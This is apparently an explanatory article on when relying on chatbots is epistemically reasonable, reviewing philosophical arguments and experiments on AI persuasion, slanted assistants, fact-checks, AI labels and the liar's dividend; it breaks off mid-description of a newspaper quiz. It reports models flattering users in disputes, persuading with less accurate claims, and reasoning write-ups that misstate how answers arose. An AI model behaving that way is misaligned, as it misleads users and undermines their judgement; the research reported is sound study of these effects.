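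This is a good answer to the charge of indifference. If a doctor stopped caring whether her diagnoses were right, they would soon get worse, because caring makes her check them. A chatbot's accuracy has other causes, such as the training text, the rewards used in post-training and the pages it retrieves. Its indifference removes one familiar reason to trust it, but a good track record could still provide another.

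Reliabilism, however, has its own well-known difficulty, which is particularly acute for chatbots. The process that produces an answer can be described in many ways. An answer about an obscure court case comes from a chatbot, from a particular model, from that model working without web search, and from that model answering a question that contains a mistake. Chatbots might be right nine times in ten overall but usually wrong under the last description. Philosophers disagree about which description determines whether a belief based on the answer is justified. Users also have a more practical problem, because they often can't tell which descriptions apply.

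Reliability also seems insufficient if the user has no idea that the system is reliable. Suppose two people get the same true answer from the same accurate chatbot. One has read an audit of its answers on this subject, and the other believes whatever appears on her screen. A strict reliabilist may count both beliefs as justified, but the second person would have believed a false answer just as readily. She was lucky that her source was accurate, and she isn't governing her beliefs in any sense defenders of autonomy would recognize.

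### Whether the fault lies in the model

In *Beyond Epistemia*, a July 2026 reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about plausible wording but think the original paper explains it badly. They argue that much of the contrast it draws between humans and language models comes from how it sets up the comparison. The paper compares a human who has a body, a social life, colleagues and institutions with a model stripped of its search tools, its users and the organization that deploys it.

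People are not especially good at the mental operations that a chatbot supposedly lacks. They mistake correlations for causes, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgment when they should. Science is reliable because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch many of these errors. A telescope doesn't perceive and a database has no memories, yet both contribute to knowledge within practices that control how people use them. For Cabitza and Colombo, the question to ask about a chatbot is which task people have handed over to it, and who checks the result and answers for it.

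In one philosophical example, two clinicians use the same model. The first asks a general-purpose chatbot. The second uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's own summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify and countersign each statement before it enters the patient's record. Although the model is unchanged, the second clinician can trace a claim to its origin, and a particular person is responsible for it.

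The example shows that a model's lack of beliefs or understanding can't settle whether relying on it is reasonable. It also makes the dispute one that evidence can help resolve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had already considered additions such as search tools, and called them partial remedies that can make matters worse by making the output more persuasive. The results on citations give this view some support, because a real link beside an unsupported claim looks like verification. A countersignature can also become a formality, as one lawyer's signature did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

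Cabitza and Colombo seem to have the stronger argument about where to look for the problem. They leave open how often the safeguards work, which depends on whether clinicians read the guideline when they are busy.

### Deference on right and wrong

Many philosophers who are willing to defer to others on medicine are uneasy about deferring on morality. Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence and describes moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals.

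The philosopher Alison Hills gives the best-known explanation of the unease. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises ethical questions. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, learns that eating meat is wrong, and accepts this without further thought. Hills allows that Eleanor might now know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong, reach that conclusion from the reasons herself, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. Eleanor would have to ask her friend again about leather shoes, for example.

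A patient who takes the right cholesterol drug without understanding it still gets the whole benefit. But Hills holds that part of acting well is acting for the reasons that make the action right. A person who keeps a promise only because an app told her to has done the right thing, but not for those reasons.

A further worry is that moral experts are hard to identify. Moral questions have no equivalent of an eclipse, which lets everyone see whose prediction was right, so a novice can't assess an expert's track record without relying on the moral judgment she was hoping to improve. People also disagree about who counts as a moral expert.

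Zagzebski disagrees. She argues that people are justified in taking moral beliefs on authority, as they are with other beliefs, when they judge conscientiously that the authority is more likely to be right than they are. She agrees with Hills that nobody can acquire moral understanding just by being told, but adds that other people can help someone toward it. Ordinary life offers her view some support, since people ask friends whether they were unfair to a colleague, and someone who knows that anger clouds his judgment may do better to take a calmer person's word for it. The colleague also has an interest in being treated fairly, whether or not the person treating him fairly understands what makes it fair.

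The two views are largely compatible, because Hills explains what people lose by deferring and Zagzebski explains when deferring may be worth that loss. If a decision is urgent and the person's own judgment is poor, not wronging someone else can matter more than understanding why the act would be wrong.

Zagzebski's defense is harder to extend from a wise friend to a chatbot. One of her critics, John Cottingham, objects that moral authorities are products of their time and may share its blind spots. She answers that people can still recognize the wisdom of figures such as Socrates and the Buddha centuries later, and that traditions protect their insights from passing fashions. A chatbot's moral answers reflect its training text, the raters' preferences and the company's instructions, any of which may change with the next update. Nor does the user have years of acquaintance to go on, as Eleanor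 does with her friend. (Experiments can measure whether people follow such advice, but not whether they ought to.)

These arguments do not count against asking a chatbot for the strongest objection to one's own view, or for the facts on which a moral question depends. If Eleanor had asked what people say for and against eating meat, and then made up her own mind, she could have gained some of the understanding that Hills values. But the chatbot might have given her a slanted selection of arguments without her noticing.

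### Conditions for reliance that respects autonomy

Marchal and colleagues, all at Google, propose that an AI system deserves trust if it is competent, open to being proved wrong, and honest about its limits. They also want it to support its users' long-term ability to think for themselves. These are mainly requirements for the system, but autonomy also depends on the user. Adding what Hardwig and Zagzebski ask of the user gives conditions that researchers could test.

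The version of the system a user has should be more accurate on the kind of question she is asking than whatever she would otherwise rely on. To test this, researchers would grade its answers alongside those that similar people get from a search engine or a professional. Marchal and colleagues add that the test should cover news as it changes. For example, if a system has been updated with the news that Leo XIV is the new pope, its other answers that depend on who the pope is should change too.

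Users should be able to discover when an answer is wrong. Marchal and colleagues want a system to set out its evidence and state what would change its conclusion. Researchers could test whether this helps by planting errors in answers and counting how many users find them in the time they would normally spend. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out is often a plausible explanation for an answer they reached in another way. Researchers should therefore also change the evidence that an answer presents as decisive and check whether the conclusion changes.

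A system that is honest about its limits is well calibrated and challenges false assumptions in the question. Its factual answers also shouldn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. If two groups of users asked the same questions but expressed opposite hopes, any systematic difference in the facts they received would be a failure.

The most direct test of a user's autonomy is whether she relies on the system less when she gets evidence that it has become less reliable, as she should if she governs her own beliefs. Zagzebski remarks that a believer who often finds her church mistaken on particular points will come to doubt its authority in general. Experimenters could lower a chatbot's accuracy on one subject, let users see some of the mistakes, and measure whether they start checking its answers on that subject while still trusting it on others. Users whose reliance does not change at all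 are not choosing their source for a reason, even if the source is a good one.

In fields where others depend on their judgment, people should still be able to do the work, or at least recognize bad work, without an AI system. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask a student what she thinks of the structure of her notes before offering to turn them into an essay. To test for a loss of skill, researchers could take the chatbot away after some months and compare its users with people who never had it. Marchal and colleagues warn that the loss might take years to appear, by which time the product under study will have changed.

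It would be absurd to demand these conditions for every question. Hardwig believes a service station attendant who tells him his oil is fine, and doesn't ask for a track record. The conditions matter more when a mistake would do more harm, and when the user is less likely to discover it.

Making an AI system's answers easy to inspect can conflict with helping people judge when to trust them. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations led people either to ignore them or to trust a system too much simply because it gave an explanation. An answer that sets out all its evidence could therefore satisfy the experts who inspect it but make ordinary users less careful. To find out whether an explanation helps, a developer would have to test it on the people who will read it.

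## Experiments on what people believe and judge after using AI

Experimenters measure how a chatbot's answers affect people by randomly assigning participants to use a chatbot, something else or nothing. Grading the answers doesn't show this effect, because a reader might reject a false answer, or accept a true one and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some of these experiments found that chatbots improved people's beliefs, and others found that chatbots misled people.

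### Learning about politics with a chatbot or a search engine

For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral), and the rest used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a seven-point scale. The two topics that a person did not research provided a baseline.

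Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. Researching a topic moved both groups toward progressive views on it by about the same amount, so any left-leaning slant in the chatbots had no detectable effect beyond that of searching.

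The paper's title overstates its results. In the statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units on average. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 units, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and his co-authors had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they point out that the interval covers that whole range. But to show that two methods are equivalent, the interval has to lie inside the range, and this one extends well beyond it on both sides. There is no sign of harm, but chatbots could still be about a third less effective than the average, or about 50% more effective.

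In a further experiment with 1,711 people, some used GPT-4o with its ordinary instructions, some used a version instructed to support whatever they already believed, and some used a version instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to belief in true and false statements. The benefit of doing research remained, which is reassuring, but the experiment compared averages. A persuasive chatbot that pushes half its users toward a claim and the other half away from it can change many minds without changing the average.

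### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Researchers have long found that corrections do little to change the minds of people committed to a conspiracy theory. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI model weakened such beliefs by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's rating and the average.) These effects are very large for a short conversation, and in *Just the Facts* (2026) the same researchers repeated the experiment to find out what caused them.

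Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A model restated the belief in one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In one of the two new studies, 903 Americans then either had a conversation in which GPT-5.2 gave reasons against the theory, read a single message it had written for them, or chatted with it about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

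Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the conversation about the theory. It fell by 11.8 points after the single message and by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat. Most people became less sure but did not change sides. Among people who started above 50, 23% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 1.5% of those who had the unrelated chat.

The other study had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Costello and his co-authors changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

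| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that the exchange is a debate | 11.9 |
| Model instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. Each altered version had about 130 participants, enough to reliably detect a difference of six or seven points but not a smaller one. Length and framing might therefore matter somewhat, but they can't account for most of the effect.

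The results also suggest that people were not simply deferring to a machine they considered impartial. Costello and colleagues combined one of the new studies with the two from 2024, which gave them 2,594 people. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversation still lowered belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could do as well if they had the same evidence at hand. Few people know enough about the moon landing, vaccines and the Kennedy assassination to answer whatever a stranger brings up.

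This suggests that even committed believers respond to evidence, which is good news about human reasoning. But participants had little chance to check that evidence during a short conversation. A chatbot could presumably have used the same method to argue for a false claim, using wrong or carefully selected facts.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, tested how a model arguing for an assigned side affects people's opinions. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people who had discussed the issue and a control group who hadn't. They also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations, using a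 model with web search whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

Emphasizing facts and evidence again worked best. Models given that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that political campaigners favor did worse than the plain instruction: restating an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point.

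But the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The difference between the versions came from OpenAI's ordinary post-training, not from training the researchers added.

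Hackenburg and his co-authors estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. A conversation with the most persuasive combination contained 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive combination, compared with about one in the average conversation.

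The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to supply a fact in every sentence presumably runs out of accurate ones. Persuasiveness and accuracy also do not always trade off. Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them detectably more persuasive.

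These results seem to conflict with the British experiment in which a persuasive GPT-4o had no detectable effect on political knowledge. The most likely explanation is that Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement toward the side the model argued for, whereas Luettgau and colleagues averaged over sides chosen at random.

The findings on length also seem to conflict. In Hackenburg's data, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but in Costello's experiment, halving the length of the replies did not weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs. The shorter conversations contained about 18 claims instead of 26. At 0.3 points per claim, that difference would reduce the effect by about 2.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect. Both findings can therefore be right, although the shorter replies had a slightly larger effect.

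Skilled people can also persuade with facts, but they have to recall them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. All the conversations took place in writing, which gave the AI an advantage because it can produce a detailed reply in seconds, while a person has to type one.

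### Fact-checks that are wrong or unsure

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how fact-checks from a chatbot affect people's belief in 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. They recruited 2,159 Americans and asked some whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. Within each group, people saw the headlines alone, with human-written fact-checks, with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, or with a button that revealed the ChatGPT fact-check.

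ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true, labeled four as false, and was unsure about the other 13.

Human fact-checks raised discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks changed it by −4.5 points (95% interval −10.0 to 0.9), so they did not help and may have done harm. The harm was clearest for headlines that ChatGPT failed to label correctly. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when its answer was uncertain. The human checks were much more accurate than ChatGPT's, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond better to a fact-check because a human wrote it.

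People who chose to press the button and read the check were more likely to believe false headlines, even when the check correctly labeled them false. They may have pressed it mostly for stories they already found believable, so this does not show that reading the check caused the belief.

Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true. Readers could not have known this, and a response such as "I don't have any information on whether this has happened" sounds like a reason for suspicion. A reader who rejected every headline labeled false and believed all the others would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. If "unsure" counts as wrong, as it did in the original analysis, ChatGPT was right about only 21, or 52.5%. An expression of doubt is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows how often the doubtful claims turn out to be true.

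ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and a current chatbot with web search would presumably mislabel fewer of these headlines. That could reduce the harm, but it might also make readers less likely to question the labels it still got wrong.

### Slant that users don't notice

Readers can compare a fact-check's verdict with other sources, but a slanted answer may contain nothing false, which leaves them less to check. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slant with hidden instructions and did not tell participants about it until the end.

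One task was to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Fisher and her co-authors estimated that, on topics conservatives usually support, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of shifting toward the conservative side by about 2.7 compared with the neutral version (0.98 on a logarithmic scale). The liberal chatbot multiplied the odds by about 0.43 for Democrats and 0.45 for Republicans.

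On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect. The neutral version had already moved participants from both parties to the left, so there may have been little room for a further shift. An apparently neutral chatbot can therefore change opinions too, though on an unfamiliar subject the change may simply come from learning about it.

In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The versions used much the same persuasive techniques and differed mainly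 in what they emphasized, such as protecting citizens or helping vulnerable residents.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognized the slant, and the chatbot seemed to influence them as much as it did those who didn't. Only about 100 people recognized it, so the experiment could easily have missed some protection from doing so. The researchers asked about bias after the conversations, so people's answers might have depended on how the conversations had gone. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people do were less affected on one measure. Fisher and colleagues recommend education about AI on that basis, but people who know more about AI may differ from others in many other ways.

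Writing assistants can influence people without holding a conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant favor one side.

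Compared with people who wrote alone, participants were twice as likely to argue for social media when their AI assistant favored it, and twice as likely to argue against it when the assistant was critical. Laziness explains only part of this effect, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was largest among those who finished quickly, but it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

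The assistant also affected what people said they believed afterward. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These shifts were much smaller than the effects on conspiracy beliefs. Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

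People's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the suggestions had gradually convinced them, the posts should have drifted that way as they wrote, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may have inferred their opinions partly from what they had just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related change in which people writing with AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the assistant's suggestions.

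In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting by people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people already have firm views on these subjects. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the AI's suggestions had more effect than prewritten arguments of the same kind.

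A system's bias can also affect judgments unrelated to politics or argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. People had a slight bias at first, which disappeared with practice. They then did 300 more rounds in which they gave their own answer, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could change theirs.

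Participants changed their answer in about a third of the rounds where the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched. Working with the algorithm also made their own judgments more biased. The algorithm answered with a single word, "sad" or "happy", so its influence cannot have come from fluent prose or a show of evidence.

### Advice about quarrels

Many people ask chatbots about disputes with partners, friends and colleagues. In these cases the chatbot gets one side's account, and there is usually no published fact to contradict it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, they did so 48% more often than human advisers. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to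 be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. (The human figure for those posts is zero, but only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict.)

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the Reddit community had decided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or did not. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

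In the live conversations, people the AI agreed with rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. This may be because people are easier to sway about a dispute they have only read about.

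People nevertheless trusted the agreeable version more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, according to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Training AI on users' ratings could therefore reward the behavior that made people less willing to apologize.

In an exploratory analysis, the agreeable chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which suggests how the agreement affected people. A friend who knows both people might have supplied that point of view.

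Every participant got advice from either an agreeable chatbot or a critical one. The experiments show that the agreeable chatbot left people surer of themselves than the critical one did, but not how either compares with getting no advice. Some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers measured willingness to apologize, not whether anyone apologized.

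Reddit users may also have blamed some writers who were in the right, and a chatbot that encourages a person in an abusive relationship to make amends could serve her badly. The more general objection to sycophancy is that the chatbot would have endorsed the user's behavior whether it was right or wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that the behavior was right.

This also helps explain why instructions to agree with the user had no detectable effect in the experiment on political knowledge. Even a model told to agree with the user tends to draw on the large published record about immigration or climate change, whereas its only evidence about a private quarrel is what the user has typed.

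### Attempts to protect users

Telling people about AI's influence has done little so far to reduce it. Digital Watch reports that warnings about the biased writing assistant, whether given before or after the task, did not prevent the shift in attitudes. Participants who knew that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory changed their beliefs about as much as those who did not. In the study of advice about quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did replacing a warm, humanlike style with a neutral one. People who considered the adviser objective were influenced more, so a neutral tone could increase the influence if it made the adviser seem more objective.

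A law that only requires companies to label AI output would therefore probably do little to reduce these effects. The results on conspiracy theories suggest one reason. If AI persuades people mainly through facts and arguments, knowing that an AI supplied them doesn't make them less convincing. Readers would need a quick way to tell whether the facts are true and what the answer has left out.

Changing the model's instructions is more promising, because instructions made a large difference in several of these experiments. Depending on a few lines of text that users never saw, the same base model produced liberal or conservative budgets, and made claims that were accurate 62% or 78% of the time. An operator could tell the model to make fewer claims, or to give the other person's side of a quarrel. But this would protect users only from careless operators, not from those who want to mislead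 them.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the person and the model answer independently and a separate step combines their answers. This keeps the model's mistakes from distorting the person's judgment before the two are combined. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's isn't enough to prevent that, since the people judging faces did so and still deferred to the AI in a third of disagreements. In the paper's reanalysis of several experiments, including the one on headlines, combining independent answers improved accuracy. The approach suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline is true, but would be hard to apply when someone is writing an essay or asking for advice about a friend.

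### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted some of their participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained.

That is a substantial effect for conversations that averaged nine minutes, although people outside a paid study may be less willing to discuss transport policy with an AI for that long. Hackenburg's follow-up covered political opinions, which may fade at a different rate from factual knowledge or the feeling of having been right in an argument.

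How much the fading matters depends on how often people return. If each conversation moves an opinion by ten points and 40% of the shift survives a month, then with monthly conversations the total shift right after each conversation would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With weekly conversations, about 81% would survive until the next one, and the total would approach 50 points. The real figure would almost certainly be lower, because repeated arguments lose their force and people hear from other sources in between. But someone who uses the same slanted chatbot every day is influenced again before the previous shift has faded much.

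## Experiments on trust in true and false information

AI falsehoods can do harm even when nobody believes them, if they lead people to doubt true reports. Warnings about AI could have the same effect. Experimenters have tested for this effect using warnings, labels and fakes that are hard to spot.

### Believing less without judging better

A warning can reduce belief in false claims without making people better at telling true claims from false ones. If belief in true claims falls from 70% to 60% and belief in false ones from 40% to 30%, the gap stays at 30 points. Researchers who measured only belief in false claims would still count the warning as a success.

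The effect of such a warning on how well people judge claims depends on how many of the claims are true. If half of 100 claims are true, people judge 65 correctly both before and after the warning. If 95 are true, they judge about 70 correctly before it and about 61 after it, because they reject nine or ten more true claims but, on average, only half a false claim more. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) worry about this second case in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, because most people encounter far more reliable news than misinformation.

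### Warnings about misinformation and AI

Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts of the kind meant to protect them from misinformation. Some saw fact-checks, some saw tips for spotting fake or biased news, and some saw news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

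In the United States, a fact-check that focused on the politician behind a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.11, so discernment improved. News coverage of misinformation was much closer to the example above, lowering ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true ones by 0.13. Adding the context that misinformation is less common than people think didn't prevent the loss of belief in true claims. In Poland, the coverage without that context worsened discernment, while in Hong Kong nothing had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

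Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a warning about AI, a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Some of their 897 Canadian participants watched it, some watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the rest watched nothing. All of them then saw eight news items, four real and four AI-generated, and judged whether each event had happened.

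The warning raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, or about four percentage points for people who would otherwise do so about half the time. The effect was about the same for real and fake news. Many of those who had watched the warning wrote that they were scared and no longer knew what to believe. The art video had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

Tulin and colleagues measured people's ability to tell real from fake with an index called d′ (d-prime):

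d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25. In the example at the start of this section, d′ is 0.78 both before and after the warning. But d′ and discernment do not always change together. If belief falls from 60% of true items and 20% of false ones to 50% and 10%, discernment stays at 40 points while d′ rises from 1.10 to 1.28, because d′ gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%.

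The average d′ in the Canadian experiment was 0.15, barely better than guessing, and the warning did not detectably change it. The researchers had chosen items that people found hard to classify, so this is weak evidence of how well people judge ordinary news. The evidence for added suspicion is also fairly weak. It came from an analysis of individual answers, and when Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's overall leaning toward "fake", the three groups didn't differ significantly.

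### Labels on accurate news

Several governments want publishers to label AI-generated content, and these labels can make readers slightly more skeptical. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, the label lowered ratings of headlines' accuracy and willingness to share them by 2.7 percentage points, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. A label reading "False" had 3.5 times that effect. Without labels, people rated the AI-written headlines as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones.

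The second experiment suggests that readers distrusted labelled articles because they assumed, unless told otherwise, that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings when the researchers said AI had done this, and also when they explained nothing. It did not lower ratings when they explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested whether labeling text as AI-generated makes readers doubt more than the text itself. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, they gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC page. Half saw a line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable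 effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news.

Half of the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The label lowered the article's score by about 0.08 points among them and by about 0.24 among the others. These estimates come from the average effect and the difference between the two groups that Wang and colleagues report. They ran the study in mid-2024, when many people in Britain knew little about AI, so the effect may well be smaller now.

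Labels also have no effect if readers overlook them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, paired one article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little among the 2,870 British participants, who were poor at recalling where the picture came from.

### The liar's dividend

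When people know that fakes are common, a politician caught doing something embarrassing can benefit by dismissing the evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022.

Participants read or watched a real report of offensive remarks by one of four politicians no longer in office. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

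Both versions worked against written reports. Compared with silence, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who disagreed that they would support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even members of the other party viewed the politician more favorably.

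Video was much harder to dismiss. In three of four tests, calling a real video a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated fake) did not detectably raise support. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, a version of the claim that attacked opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Partisan feeling may have been stronger then, but people had also become more familiar with deepfakes.

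It isn't clear how much of the dividend depends on AI, or even on public worry about fakes. Another of the experiments included a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim of misinformation did better by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians who claim misinformation may therefore be getting roughly the same benefit that liars have always got from a plain denial, though Schiff and colleagues point out that worry about fakes could also be making plain denials more effective.

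The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but an apology probably raises trust by confirming that the journalists were right. In one experiment, adding a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim appeared to cancel the gain.

The finding on video may already be out of date. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany, mostly students, saw real footage of an American state legislator slurring their words, along with the allegation that the legislator was drunk. Those who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake were more inclined to think it had been manipulated than those who read an apology. They also rated the legislator's leadership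 higher, at about 4.2 out of 7 compared with 3.0.

A politician who apologizes for being drunk has admitted it, so part of this gap is the damage done by the admission. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't show that lying works better than saying nothing, which Schiff and colleagues had tested for video. Slurred speech may also be easier to blame on manipulation than a whole offensive sentence, and these viewers mostly didn't know the politicians. The result does show that seeing a real video doesn't reliably protect people from a false claim that it is fake. As in most of the American experiments, the claim had no detectable effect on trust in the media.

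### A newspaper's quiz

Survey answers may not predict how people later get their news. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) therefore worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, to follow its readers after an experiment. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a short online quiz at the newspaper's invitation. Half had to pick out the AI-generated images from three pairs of pictures. The other half had to identify the countries where similar pictures were taken.

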